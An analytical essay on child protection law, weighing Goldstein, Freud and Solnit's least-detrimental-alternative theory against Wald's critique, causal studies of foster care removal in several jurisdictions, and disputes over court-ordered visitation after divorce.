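Their third argument was that parents should have fair warning of what conduct could lead to losing their children, and that vague laws allow officials to punish poor and minority families for living differently. This is a good reason to make laws precise, but a precise law does not have to be narrow. For example, a ban on locking a child in a closet for more than an hour would give parents fair warning.

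The remaining argument is about liberty. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wrote that minimum intervention accorded with their "firm belief as citizens in individual freedom and human dignity", and Solnit called the protection of family privacy a value preference. Someone who holds this value could oppose an intervention even if it would help the child a little. Research on children cannot refute that position, but Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's expertise in child development gives it no extra authority.

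Guggenheim reached a standard about as narrow as the 1979 grounds without relying on the psychological argument. He would have allowed compulsory intervention only when a child faced an imminent risk of death or disfigurement. His reasons were a belief in limited government and a concern about class bias. He cites state studies in which at least 80 to 90 percent of families with children in foster care were below the poverty line. A wealthy single mother who falls ill can hire a governess until she recovers, while a poor one may have to turn to an agency and then struggle to get her children back.

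### Why serious injury would end parental rights

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted the state to stay out of most families, but if a parent had seriously injured a child, or tried to, they wanted the court to end that parent's rights permanently. They reasoned that such maltreatment leaves psychological scars that last long after the body has healed, so the child can never again feel safe and wanted with that parent. Continuity is supposed to protect that feeling, which the tie to the parent could no longer provide.

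The high threshold also makes a drastic response easier to defend, since only extreme cases would meet it. A long attempt to reform the parents would leave the child in temporary care, or at home under the kind of supervision the authors considered harmful. They wanted the child to belong fully to one family or another as soon as possible. They discussed at length the case of Maria Colwell, an English girl killed after the authorities left her with her mother despite substantial evidence of brutal treatment.

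The book proposes milder measures on other grounds. If parents had repeatedly failed to prevent injuries, officials should make every effort to keep the child at home. If parents had refused life-saving treatment, the court should authorise the treatment and interfere no further. The book is less clear about termination than it first appears. Wald points out that the text calls for termination several times, but the model code does not make it automatic. Besharov reads the code as forbidding the return of a child removed after an assault.

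Goldstein, Freud and Solnit told judges not to trust long-term predictions, but their claim that an injured child can never feel safe with the parent again is a prediction of that kind. It may be true of many children who have been tortured or nearly killed. For a teenager whose father broke her arm in a single drunken rage, a court would need evidence about her in particular. Guggenheim wanted an equally high bar for intervening but reached the opposite conclusion about terminating parental rights, which he would have allowed only when almost everyone agreed that it was the right remedy.

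### Wald's review

Wald shared many of Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's worries. He wanted the state to "intervene less, but do it well", to remove children before a hearing only if they were in extreme physical danger, and to decide within a year to eighteen months whether parents could provide care. His main complaint was that the three considered the harms of intervention but never its benefits.

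Wald tested the 1979 grounds for intervention on cases he was involved in at the time. In one, a child was locked in a room every day without any human contact, but was fed and not severely beaten. In another, a mother who believed that kidnappers were coming never let her two children leave the house. In a third, a mother allowed her boyfriend to sexually abuse her young child. He thought the grounds would not let the state intervene in any of the three. To justify that result, one has to believe that official involvement would probably hurt these children more than their parents were hurting them.

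The claim that state intervention itself harms children is hardest to believe when the child would stay at home. Wald noted that the evidence for continuity comes from children separated from their parents, so it is little evidence of how a caseworker's visits affect a family. He knew of no data showing that supervision destroys a child's faith in the parents, or that children need to think their parents all-powerful. Schoolchildren already know that teachers and employers can tell adults what to do. Even if supervision did weaken a child's faith in the parents, he doubted that this could be worse than going blind or suffering severe emotional abuse.

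Wald also found the second book inconsistent with the first. The 1973 book required a psychological parent to provide affection and stimulation as well as physical care. The 1979 book seemed to presume that any parent who was physically present filled this role, unless the parent had done something extreme. Wald wrote that many parents in neglect cases are too withdrawn through mental illness or addiction to provide affection and stimulation, and that their children may have no real attachment to protect. He may have overstated this, since the research Davis cites found strong, anxious attachments even to abusive carers. But a child's attachment to her mother is no reason to keep out a helper who might make the mother kinder.

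Wald also criticised the book's use of shocking cases. In one, officials took a boy from his white mother because she lived with a Black man in a Black neighbourhood. In another, a social worker removed six children after a twenty-minute visit in which she saw only one of them. The other five passed through fifteen foster homes and eight institutions over the next four years. Wald agreed that the removals were outrageous, but argued that a law requiring proof of specific harm and a hearing before removal would have prevented them without excluding so many other children from protection. Supporters of intervention could make an equally weak argument from the case of the child in the closet.

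Wald thought the medical ground for intervention showed most clearly that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit sometimes put other values ahead of children. They described a judge who ordered surgery on a fifteen-year-old, Kevin Sampson, to remove a large growth from his face. Wald replied that even if the judge was wrong, it does not follow that parents should be free to let a child lose her sight when a simple operation would save it. Besharov gives congenital glaucoma and cataracts as examples. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit saw no social consensus on medical choices short of life and death, but surely most people agree that a child should be able to see. The three were also willing to let courts decide whether a life was "worth living", which is a much vaguer question.

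Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would enforce immunisation laws because those laws apply to every family and parents know in advance what is required. By the same reasoning, a legislature could pass an equally general law requiring safe treatment to prevent blindness. Such a law would meet their demand for fair warning and leave judges little discretion.

Wald's last objections concern how courts and parents would react to the new rules. Relying on criminal convictions would make sexual abuse cases slower and harder to prove. A young child might have to testify in open court, under pressure from both parents, while the accused lived at home on bail. Automatic termination could make judges reluctant to find that a parent had caused an injury, and parents would fight every accusation because they had so much to lose. Parents often negotiate an outcome before any finding, so a child who gets a lawyer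 only after the finding may get one too late.

Wald describes a nine-year-old boy whose mother beat him with a paddle for soiling himself, leaving him bruised and limping. The boy feared the beatings but was attached to her and wanted to stay. Under court supervision she stopped hitting him, he received medical treatment and the soiling ended. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would either have left him unprotected or, if a court had called the beating an attempt at serious injury, ended his mother's rights. The case shows that their scheme excluded supervision even though it can be less harmful than either of those outcomes. One success does not prove that supervision usually works, however, and Wald admitted that the evidence for treatment came mostly from clinicians reporting on their own programmes.

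Wald preferred the standards he had drafted for the bar association. They would cover more kinds of harm than the 1979 list but fewer than existing law, require strong proof, presume that the child should stay at home, and have the court explain how its intervention would help.

### Children below the bar

Abuse that begins with minor injuries can get worse. Wald cites a study of 248 abused children who returned home from foster care, 108 of whom were abused again. These children had already been in foster care, so the figure does not measure how often a first minor injury leads to something worse. It also gives the authors some support, since it suggests that sending an abused child home is dangerous.

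Besharov pointed out that each ground allows the full range of measures, from compulsory counselling to termination of parental rights. This fault may matter more than any particular exclusion. A threshold high enough for termination is too high for counselling, and lowering it to allow counselling would expose families to termination. He reports that agencies handled more than 80 percent of cases without going to court or using foster care, so the milder measures were the usual ones. Separate thresholds for supervision, removal and termination would fit the authors' concern with the least intrusive measure better than a single one.

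Goldstein, Freud and Solnit knew that their grounds for intervention would leave out "some children whom we would wish to protect". They accepted this because they thought any wording broad enough to include those children would also expose many families to arbitrary interference. Goldstein placed the burden of proof on anyone who would break a child's ties. This is fair when the state seeks to remove a child, but less persuasive when it proposes a few months of supervision. However, a caseworker who visits every week may also find more reasons to remove the child.

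### Whose autonomy?

The historian Linda Gordon questioned the idea of the autonomous family. Her *Child Abuse, Gender, and the Myth of Family Independence* (1984) drew on case records of the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a private agency founded in 1878. After the agency's first ten years, family members made 60 percent of the complaints whose source was known, most often women, followed by children. They asked for help even though the agency most often responded by removing children, which mothers dreaded more than fathers did.

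Gordon describes the Amatos, an Italian immigrant family who were clients of the agency from 1910 to 1916. Mrs Amato reported that her husband drank, gambled and beat her. The agents at first thought him "a good and sober man" and blamed her for managing his wages badly. They came to believe her after she repeatedly appeared with severe bruises and her father-in-law confirmed her account. Later her daughter from an earlier marriage went to the agency alone and brought an agent back to the house. Mr Amato served six months for assault, came home more violent, and beat the children about the head. The case closed without a resolution.

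Gordon argues that phrases such as "intervention into the family" hide conflicts like this one, because "the family" usually stands for the father's interests. If officials stay out, they protect the privacy of the most powerful person in the home. Her evidence does not show that intervention usually worked, and much of it supports the authors' view of officials as prejudiced and clumsy. The agents disliked the smell of garlic in Italian kitchens and thought any woman who drank spirits was an unfit mother. But Mrs Amato found even this agency useful in her struggle with her husband.

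The 1979 scheme would have given her some help. She could have accepted voluntary services, or separated from her husband and asked a court to decide custody. His attacks on the children might also have met the ground of serious bodily injury. But a rule that ended a violent parent's rights would have raised the stakes of reporting him, and a court might have asked whether she had repeatedly failed to protect the children. Her greatest fear was losing them, so the rule could have discouraged her from going to the agency at all.

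Frances Olsen argues in *The Myth of State Intervention in the Family* that a state which enforces any laws at all makes political choices, so it cannot simply stay out of the family. For example, police who return a runaway girl to her father are using public force to uphold his authority. Olsen's argument undermines the claim that leaving parents alone is neutral. It doesn't settle what the threshold for intervention should be, because investigating and deciding not to investigate still affect the child differently.

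In his interview, Goldstein did not answer Gordon's point about conflict inside the family. He described autonomy as a right that parent and child share, in which the child has a right to a parent who can raise her without state interference. This account works well when the danger comes from a caseworker who objects to dirty dishes, his own example, but badly when it comes from the parent. His reply on poverty was stronger. He said the state should first provide the money, food and shelter a family needs, and that removing a child only because the parents lacked these things was child abuse by the state.

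He hoped that the guidelines would give poor parents a basis for challenging officials, but he did not think wording alone could restrain anyone. It seemed to him that German officials applied narrow laws intrusively, while French officials intervened less than their broad laws allowed. If he was right, even the strictest list of grounds would protect families only where judges and social workers accepted the reasons for it.

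## Does removal from home harm children more than staying?

When Wald argued in 1980 that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit had ignored the benefits of intervention, nobody could measure its benefits or harms very well. Since 2007, economists have been able to estimate how removal affects one group of children, those whose cases could have gone either way. For these children, removal led to worse outcomes in Illinois and Sweden but better outcomes in Michigan.

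### Why simple comparisons mislead

People who spent time in foster care often do badly as adults. They make up close to a fifth of American prisoners, according to *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline* (Baron and Gross, 2022). Kääriälä and Hiilamo examined 20 Scandinavian studies and found that young adults who had been in care did worse than the general population on every type of outcome, from schooling to early death. Their work is cited in *Protocol* (Dalgaard, Bondebjerg and colleagues, 2024), the plan for a review of ways to keep children out of care.

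But agencies remove children who are already doing badly, so these figures can't show the effect of removal itself. A fairer comparison is with children who faced similar risks and stayed with their parents. Goemans and colleagues pooled 31 studies and found that these children had about as many problems as children in foster care. This could mean that foster care doesn't help, or that the foster children started out worse off and care stopped them from falling further behind.

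Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as a parent's income or an earlier report of abuse, but not for what a caseworker saw in the home and never wrote down. Selection can also make removal look better than it would be for other children. If agencies choose well, they remove the children with the most to gain, so even a good average result for foster children would be weak evidence about doubtful cases.

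### Strict and lenient investigators

Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, used the way Illinois assigned cases to get around these problems. A typical child protection team had eight investigators, who took new cases in rotation to share the work, so which investigator a family got was close to random. Some investigators were much more likely than others to recommend removal, so similar children had different chances of entering foster care.

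*Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle, 2008) compares children assigned to lenient and strict investigators. Of every 100 children assigned to a lenient investigator, at the 10th percentile of strictness, 14 entered foster care and 25 were arrested as adults. For a strict investigator, at the 90th percentile, the numbers were 21 and 28. If the seven extra removals caused the three extra arrests, they raised those seven children's chance of arrest by three sevenths, or about 43 percentage points. Doyle's full calculations give an increase of 22 or 39 points, depending on the statistical method.

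This division is valid only if an investigator's strictness affects children solely through removal. If strict investigators also sent more parents to drug treatment, the comparison would mix the effects of treatment and removal. The method also assumes that a strict investigator would remove any child whom a lenient one would remove. Nobody can fully test these assumptions, but researchers can check whether strict investigators got harder cases. In Illinois, Doyle found that a child's age, race, sex and type of alleged maltreatment barely predicted the investigator's strictness. He left out sexual abuse cases because specially trained investigators handled them.

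The 43 points describe only the seven children, because both investigators would have removed the other 14 and neither would have removed the remaining 79. Every study that uses this method measures the effect only on borderline children, about whom officials could reasonably disagree, so it can't show whether a child whose father has nearly killed her is better off in foster care. Such studies are still useful to a legislature that wants to make removal slightly easier or harder, since borderline children are the ones the change would affect.

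### Results from four places

*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) applied the method to Michigan, and *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Rhode Island. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) compared judges instead of investigators in Sweden, where courts also assign child protection cases in rotation and the judge decides only whether to remove the child.

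In the table, "points" means percentage points. The comparison figures for Illinois are averages for all the children studied, while those for Michigan and Sweden are estimates for borderline children who stayed at home.

| Children studied | Outcome | Comparison figure | Estimated effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago area, 15,039 school-age children | Appearance in juvenile court | 17% | 35 points higher |
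| Illinois, 20,091 school-age girls | Birth as a teenager | 35% | 29 points higher |
| Illinois, 30,415 school-age children | Quarterly earnings as an adult | $1,044 | $1,296 lower |
| Illinois outside the Chicago area, 23,254 children | Prison sentence as an adult | 7% | 18 to 23 points higher |
| Michigan, 242,233 investigations of school pupils | New allegation of maltreatment | 25.5% | 13.2 points lower |
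| Same Michigan pupils | Maths score | – | 0.36 standard deviations higher |
| Rhode Island, girls first investigated before age six | Maths and reading scores | – | 1.37 standard deviations higher |
| Same Rhode Island girls | Repeating a school year | – | 42.6 points lower |
| Sweden, 11,061 court cases | Death by the year the child turned 19 | 1.8% | 6.8 points higher |

Michigan's gain of 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, would move a pupil from the 33rd to the 46th percentile in the state. Borderline children there also attended about ten more days of school a year when investigators removed them. The results for maths scores in Michigan and teenage births in Illinois are less certain than most of the others.

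Some of these effects are too large to take literally. The estimated loss of earnings in Illinois is larger than average earnings. The test score gain in Rhode Island is far above the 0.81 standard deviations that girls gained from the Perry Preschool, a well-known early education programme. The method magnifies small errors because it attributes a small difference among many children to the few whose placement changed. In the arrest example, two extra arrests instead of three would have cut the estimate from 43 points to 29. Doyle concluded only that borderline children were unlikely to gain much from foster care, at least in the outcomes he studied.

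That conclusion does not hold in Michigan, where Baron and Gross found that foster care substantially reduced adult arrests, convictions and imprisonment among children for whom removal was a borderline decision. Gross and Baron could also statistically rule out that foster care in Michigan had increased juvenile delinquency as much as Doyle estimated for Illinois.

The Rhode Island evidence is weaker. Bald and colleagues found no clear effect on young boys or on children of either sex aged six or older, but their estimates were too imprecise to exclude large benefits or harms. Their sample also included only cases in which investigators had confirmed abuse or neglect. Gross and Baron objected that the investigator who confirms abuse also recommends removal, so the children in confirmed cases may differ from one investigator to the next. When they restricted their own data to confirmed cases,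 the estimated benefits were much smaller. Bald and colleagues checked a limited set of unconfirmed cases and found no significant sign of this bias.

### Deaths in Swedish care

Helénsdotter's result is the most alarming, but it is based on few deaths. Of the children in her main sample, 80 died by the year they turned 19, more than half of them by suicide. She estimated that removal had caused 22 of these deaths, though other plausible assumptions gave figures from 5 to 37. In her own simulation, a study of this size would detect an effect as large as the one she found only about 30 percent of the time. Studies with so little statistical power tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect.

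The case files support Helénsdotter's conclusion. She asked local authorities about removed children who had died of unnatural causes and got information on 56 of them. Thirty-five had died while in care and two more within two weeks of leaving. Failings in care, most often poor psychiatric treatment, had contributed to 55 percent of the deaths. In Sweden, a child who moves to another area has to join a new queue for psychiatric care. Among children whose cases were borderline, removal led to fewer planned psychiatric appointments but more hospital admissions for mental illness, and suicides had risen noticeably by the ninth month.

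Helénsdotter found little evidence that long-distance moves or frequent changes of placement explained the increase in deaths, but she acknowledged that her measures might miss important disruptions. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would have blamed such broken ties. The quality of the local child welfare authority seemed to matter more. Removal by authorities in the top quarter for quality had almost no effect on deaths from suicide and overdose. This suggests that separation alone did not cause the increase, although good authorities may also differ from others in ways besides quality.

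The Swedish study also does not quite compare leaving home with staying there. In 80 percent of cases, officials had already taken the child into emergency care before the judge ruled. Many of the children whom judges "did not remove" had therefore spent days or weeks away before returning. The study could easily miss a harm that begins with the first night away, because it would affect both groups.

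According to the University of Gothenburg's *Increased risk of suicide and crime after court ordered child removal*, Helénsdotter wanted better care for the children courts remove, and warned against concluding that courts should stop ordering care.

### Why the answers differ

Gross and Baron think the most likely reason for the contrast between Michigan and Illinois is how long children stayed in care and how often they moved. The median stay in Illinois in the earlier period was more than two years longer than in Michigan. In 1998, 45 percent of Illinois foster children had lived in at least three homes, compared with 31 percent in Michigan during the later study. This explanation fits what Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wrote about delay and repeated moves. But the two states differed in many ways, and national policy changed between the studies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect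 of a shorter stay.

An experiment in Chile gives more direct evidence about time in care. MIT Sloan (2025) reports that children who received legal aid left foster care about 30 percent faster and did better in the long term. The programme also involved social services, so the shorter stay may not account for all of the improvement. We also can't tell from this result whether the children should have entered care at all.

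The evidence on age fits Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's theory less well. They expected separation to hurt young children most, but Dalgaard and colleagues find that the causal studies usually show better results for children who entered care younger. In Michigan, the gains were large for children aged ten or under and small and uncertain for older ones. Doyle estimated that foster care raised juvenile delinquency by 45 points among children aged ten or over. His estimate for younger children was only 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. His study of adult arrests, however, found similar effects in both age groups.

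Older children may do worse because they enter care for different reasons. Officials usually remove a young child to protect her from her parents, but may remove a teenager because of his own drug use or crime. In Helénsdotter's main sample, the average age was 14, and about 59 percent of the petitions cited the child's behaviour, alone or together with conditions at home. Some of these teenagers then lived with others who had similar problems. Helénsdotter found that violence or other harmful influence from peers had contributed to at least a fifth of the deaths she had information on.

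Stockholm University's *New Report*, on Matthew Lindquist's review of social care and crime, recommends foster homes over institutions. This is sensible, but it probably would not have prevented the Swedish deaths by itself, because the estimated effect on mortality was about as large among children who were unlikely to enter an institution or group home.

Changes in the parents' behaviour seem to explain much of the benefit in Michigan. During the first year, children in borderline cases did no better in foster care than at home. The gains appeared three to five years after removal, when most had returned to their parents. They had spent an average of 19 months in care, and 85 percent of those who left went home. While the children were in care, their parents worked with social workers on problems such as addiction, unemployment and housing, and a judge had to agree that the home was safe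 before the children returned. Adults who had maltreated a child were less likely to maltreat any child later if investigators had placed the first child in foster care.

The comparison depends just as much on what happens to children who stay at home. Michigan offered some families counselling, parenting classes or drug treatment without removing the child, but Gross and Baron found that these services had little effect on children. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit thought that even gentle supervision harmed a child. The Michigan results don't clearly support that view, though the study mostly measured school records and reports of maltreatment, not children's faith in their parents.

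If the same services helped only after removal, parents may have needed the threat of losing their child to change. Dalgaard and colleagues mention this possibility, but also note that parents whose children were in care may have received different help. Which explanation is right matters for the Family First Prevention Services Act, which lets American states spend up to $8 billion of federal foster care money on keeping children at home. Gross and Baron argue that states need more effective services if they want to reduce foster care safely. Lindquist is more hopeful about such services and, according to Stockholm University, concludes that early help within the family works best.

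### Laws that require a comparison

In *Nicholson v. Scoppetta* (2004), New York's highest court required judges to weigh the risk of leaving a child at home against the harm that removal might do. New York City's child welfare agency had removed children from mothers who were beaten by their partners, because the children had witnessed the violence. The court held that witnessing the violence did not by itself prove neglect and that the law contained no general presumption in favour of removal. Judges must also ask whether reasonable efforts, such as ordering the violent partner to leave, could reduce the danger without removing the child.

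*Nicholson* kept the phrase "best interests", but its method is close to the least detrimental alternative standard. The ruling would also have helped Mrs Amato, whose greatest fear was losing her children if she reported her husband. She could have argued that the agency should protect the family from him before it considered removing the children.

European human rights law puts more weight on the family tie. Dalgaard and colleagues describe *Strand Lobben and Others v. Norway* (2019), in which the European Court of Human Rights called the child's best interests paramount but said they generally require the child to keep her family ties. The state may cut those ties only in very exceptional circumstances. It must treat a care order as temporary and try to reunite the family as soon as reasonably feasible. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child similarly forbids separating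 children from their parents against their will unless this serves the child's best interests.

Under these rules, a court should keep a child with the family unless there are strong reasons not to. *Nicholson* adds that the court must weigh the harm of removal even when the danger at home is real. To do this properly, a judge needs some idea of where the child will go. In Sweden, the judge decides whether conditions at home or the child's own behaviour justify care, and the local authority then chooses the placement. The court papers may name an institution but rarely include anything about a foster family. A Swedish judge therefore usually lacks the information needed to apply Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's definition, which requires a "specific placement".

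### A rule of least harm when systems differ

The causal studies support the claim that removal can badly hurt children in borderline cases when foster care is long, unstable or poor, but not the broader claim that removal generally hurts these children more than staying. Two judges could therefore hear the same evidence about a boy's parents and correctly reach different decisions if one works in a state like Michigan and the other in a state like Illinois in the 1990s. The 1973 standard allows for this because it compares actual placements, while the 1979 grounds set the same threshold regardless of the quality of local foster care.

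The evidence gives less support to the standard's reliance on short-term predictions. Such predictions would have been a good guide in Sweden, where the suicides rose within months. In Michigan, a judge who looked one year ahead would have seen a child losing her home and no sign of improvement to justify it. The benefits came later, after she had returned home. A judge could take such benefits into account by knowing how similar children in the state had fared, without having to predict this particular girl's future.

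The Michigan findings also raise a problem for Goldstein's view that returning a child adds a second loss to the first. Most of the borderline children removed there went through both separations, and they still did better on average than children who stayed. This may be because the stays were fairly short. They averaged 19 months, while in Wald's account of the 1979 book, foster parents would have displaced the parents of a child over three after two years. The children may also have grieved in ways that school attendance and maltreatment reports do not measure.

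Judges should be careful with these averages because a child in court may not be a borderline case. The Michigan results don't justify removing a child whom nearly every investigator would leave at home. But an agency that asks to remove a child should be able to tell the court how long its foster children usually stay, how often they move and whether they keep their doctors. If it has never found out, Goldstein's burden of proof seems right, because the agency controls the conditions of care and is best placed to learn how they affect children.

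## Who should decide whether the other parent may visit?

Courts also separate children from parents when they award custody after a divorce, and they usually order visits to limit the loss. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted courts to stop ordering visits. Under their 1973 rule, the parent without custody would have "no legally enforceable right to visit with the child", and the custodial parent alone would decide. A father who won custody could let his daughter see her mother every weekend, only at Christmas or never, and he could change his mind at any time. The New York judge Alfred Weiner (1978) quoted the rule in *Seneca v. Seneca* but declined to follow it.

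The rule did not ban visits, and it applied only to parents who had asked a court to settle custody. Goldstein said in his interview that he and his co-authors favoured joint custody "if everybody wants to cooperate". He expected that, a year later, some custodial parents would badly want the other parent to show an interest.

He was less welcoming of joint custody agreements in a 1984 article that Batt discusses, calling them a "fad" and objecting to courts writing one into a decree even if both parents asked. He thought that if the parents later fell out, a court should quickly give one of them custody and full control over visits. Batt complains that under this approach nobody has any legally protected rights, so either parent can abandon the agreement on a whim.

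### Why one parent should decide

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit started from the claim that children struggle to keep good relationships with two parents who are hostile to each other. A girl may feel that enjoying a day with her father betrays her mother. They thought such conflicts of loyalty could destroy her relationship with both parents.

They also thought the child had little to gain from the visits. A parent who appears on alternate Saturdays cannot give the daily care that is central to their theory, and a court cannot ensure that the visits it orders go well. A child who sees a judge overrule her mother also learns that her mother is not fully in charge. The three authors believed this weakened the one relationship she could still depend on, just when she needed a single person to answer her questions and protect her from outsiders.

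The claim about divided loyalty is in tension with the claim that visiting parents matter little. A child feels torn between two parents only if she cares about both. Goldstein and his co-authors could reply that her tie to the absent parent dates from before the divorce and will fade without daily care, but a custodial parent who stops the visits helps to weaken that tie.

Existing law gives more support to the claim about authority. Emery (2008) points out that American courts refuse to settle child-rearing disputes between married parents. In *Sisson v. Sisson*, New York's highest court held that courts could not settle such disputes unless they involved something immoral or harmful to the child. If judges leave married parents alone, it seems less strange to leave a divorced mother alone too. However, married parents whom a judge turns away still live with the child and have to work something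 out, whereas a judge who refuses to decide about visits leaves the decision to the parent with custody.

### Solnit's testimony about Joanna

Solnit defended the rule in court in *Pierce v. Yerkovich* (Elwyn, 1974), a case about a five-year-old girl, Joanna. Her unmarried parents had lived together until she was two and three quarters. Her mother then left, encouraged the father's visits for about a year and later stopped nearly all of them. By the time of the hearing, the mother had married another man and had a baby with him. The judge, Hugh Elwyn, recorded that Joanna hid her face from her father when he visited and once called him a dirty rat.

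Solnit examined Joanna twice and testified for the mother. He found Joanna anxious and insecure, but thought she was afraid of losing her family, not afraid of her father. One visit had taken her away from home soon after the baby arrived. He advised that her mother and stepfather should decide whom she saw, because continued conflict over visits could damage her ability to think and to relate to people. The father's psychiatrist, Bernard Kalina, thought Joanna loved her father and was rejecting him to please her mother. He expected her to feel rejected and confused if the visits ended.

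Elwyn accepted Solnit's observations but "totally" rejected the remedy. He thought no parent could safely hold "a power so susceptible of abuse" after a bitter separation. He gave the father alternate weekends and a month each summer, recognizing that the visits might upset Joanna for a while but judging that they served her long-term interests. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit distrusted such long-term predictions, although Solnit's warning about Joanna's development was also one.

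The evidence also supported a compromise. If Joanna was afraid of being taken from her home, short visits nearby might have reassured her. A special guardian who reported to the court recommended roughly this and advised against further trips to the father's house in Florida. Elwyn said he agreed with her, but he let the father travel anywhere with Joanna during the summer month.

### The child's tie and the parent's power

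Goldstein and his co-authors' own theory supports a serious objection. A father who bathed his son every evening until last month is a psychological parent by their definition, and their guideline on continuity should protect the boy's tie to him. Yet quickly awarding custody to one of two equally suitable parents could end all the boy's contact with the other. They thought this kind of loss did serious harm when an agency caused it, and it is hard to see why it would do less harm when a mother causes it.

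Elwyn's worry about power applies to kind parents as well as vindictive ones. Batt notes that custodial parents have good and bad periods, and that some use their children to meet their own emotional needs. He quotes Bruno Bettelheim's view that things cannot get as bad in an Israeli kibbutz, where several people care for each infant, as they can between an infant and a lone mother. The 1979 proposals would also have kept officials away from most families, so a visiting father might be one of the few outsiders who saw the child regularly, and the mother could exclude him too.

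Visits can also expose a child to a violent parent. *Gender discrimination in Swedish family courts* (Ngaosuvan, Hagberg and Sikström, 2024) cites an investigation of custody disputes by Sweden's gender equality agency, which found criminal convictions for violence in 20 percent of the cases and accusations without enough evidence for a conviction in another 44 percent. Under the 1973 rule, a mother could stop visits at once without proving her accusation. That would protect the child if the accusation was true, but a mother whose accusation was false could also remove a good father from the child's life, and no court could order her to let him back.

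Letting the parent with custody decide about visits would also give parents more to lose in every custody case. A parent who loses custody today can usually expect to go on seeing the child. If losing might mean never seeing the child again, a parent who would have settled for weekend visits has a reason to fight for custody. A parent who is sure of winning could demand the house in return for a promise of visits, then break the promise.

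Swedish figures suggest that parents respond to such incentives. In 2006, conflict between parents became a legal ground for giving one of them sole custody, which Ngaosuvan and colleagues think encouraged parents to magnify their conflicts. The number of custody cases doubled after the reform and levelled off at about 7,000 a year. This fits their explanation, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. High stakes might also persuade some parents to settle, if each fears losing everything. That is less likely when the standard favours whoever has done most of the caring, because the main carer can expect to win.

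### The parent who never turns up

Goldstein replied that his critics ignored what court orders do to the child and the custodial parent. He described a child who, on a court's instructions, is dressed and waiting at the door for a parent who never comes. The custodial parent must deal with the disappointment each time. Yet courts do not hold the absent parent in contempt, because they recognise they cannot force an adult to visit. In Goldstein's view, this gives "a veto power" to the person who has no daily responsibility for the child.

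Weiner's order in *Seneca* illustrates the imbalance. The father could take his daughter out every Saturday from nine to four, and the mother could not refuse. He could choose not to come, but he had to give 48 hours' notice either way.

This is a fair complaint about one-sided orders, but a court could address it by suspending the visits of a parent who repeatedly fails to appear. The complaint does not justify ending the visits of a father who has come on time every Saturday for two years. Goldstein also said that the parents who demand access most vehemently often tire of it soon, but he added that he knew only of examples and was not stating a general rule.

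Goldstein's daughter suggested that children may be better off learning to cope with an unreliable parent than feeling that the parent is banished. He called this a legitimate personal position but objected to the state imposing it on everyone, and he wanted people with different ideas about child-rearing to be free to follow them. But in a visiting dispute, two parents have different ideas about the same child, so respect for parents' judgment can't settle which of them should prevail. Goldstein's case for letting the custodial parent decide depends on his claim that a child needs one person in charge.

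### Courts and legislatures went the other way

Elwyn and Weiner were typical, since Taub found that courts generally rejected exclusive control in divorce cases and increasingly let grandparents and stepparents visit as well. According to *Child Custody Law Needs a Course Correction*, 90 percent of California custody orders in 1968 and 1972 gave one parent sole custody and the other reasonable visitation. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would have kept sole custody and abolished the right to visit, but American legislatures preserved that right and moved towards joint custody, on which 23 states had passed laws by 1982.

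Goldstein's daughter told him that courts followed his ideas when they ended the rights of poor parents but ignored his ideas in middle-class divorces, perhaps because judges identified with the fathers. He answered that he wanted to make judges aware of this kind of sympathy. He also blamed legislatures for enacting "the fad of the moment".

Later law has remained contrary to his rule. According to *Divorce and Separation § 891*, a section of the legal encyclopedia American Jurisprudence 2d hosted by FindLaw, American courts should deny a parent visits only in extraordinary and exceptional circumstances. The section cites a 2001 North Dakota decision holding that visits are a right of the child as well as a privilege of the parent. A New York court likewise called them a joint right of parent and child in a 2006 ruling published on Leagle. New York courts do sometimes stop visits. In *Nacson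 v. Nacson* (1990), the appeal judges required substantial evidence that visits would harm the child, found it in the record and upheld the suspension of a father's visits.

Illinois law presumed that parents without custody should have visits, but the Illinois Supreme Court did not apply this presumption in *In re Parentage of J.W.* (2013), where a man sought visits after a finding that he was the biological father. His request depended on the ordinary best interests factors.

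Some laws reverse the 1973 rule. Gould (2015), in *When Binding Loyalty Creates Loyalty Binds*, notes that a common factor in deciding custody is whether a parent supports the child's relationship with the other parent. A mother who refuses visits may therefore weaken her own claim to custody. This gives parents a reason to cooperate, but it could make a mother afraid to object to visits she has good reason to think are dangerous.

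### Shared care by choice and by order

*Child Custody Law Needs a Course Correction* argues that the law of the 1970s and 1980s went further than the evidence supported and often treated goals as if they had been achieved. Batt relies on several researchers from that period. Susan Steinman found that the joint-custody children she studied clearly had two psychological parents and were attached and loyal to both. Judith Wallerstein, who observed children of divorce at home and at school over a long period, found that both parents remained emotionally important to them. Joan Kelly found that children did better psychologically when they had contact with both parents.

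These findings are evidence against any general claim that a child cannot stay close to two separated parents. They are weaker evidence about the parents Goldstein had in mind, who were in court because they could not agree. Parents who choose to share care probably already get on better than parents whom a judge orders to share it. Wallerstein found that some parents never overcame their hostility, and that joint custody would not work for them.

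An average can mislead a judge. Suppose that 100 families share care, 80 by choice and 20 by court order. If the children do well in 72 of the families that chose it and 10 of those ordered into it, the overall success rate is 82 percent. A judge who compares this with a rate of 70 percent under sole custody might order shared care for the next family, although such orders succeed only half the time. As with removal, the judge needs to know how similar families fare under each arrangement.

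Buchanan (2008) reports that most children want to keep a relationship with both parents, but that many experts expect contact to benefit them only if there is little conflict between the parents and the parenting is good. This supports Goldstein's reluctance to order visits in bitter cases, but gives less support to his solution, which lets one of the two people in the conflict decide.

A court can sometimes shield the child from conflict without ending contact. The mother in *Seneca* agreed to visits, but only in her home and in her presence. Her psychiatrist recommended this arrangement for any child under three or four, and the girl was not quite three. The court's psychiatrist found that tension between the parents upset the girl during visits in the home, and that she was old enough to leave her mother briefly. Weiner moved the visits elsewhere and, with both parents' consent, ordered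 counselling.

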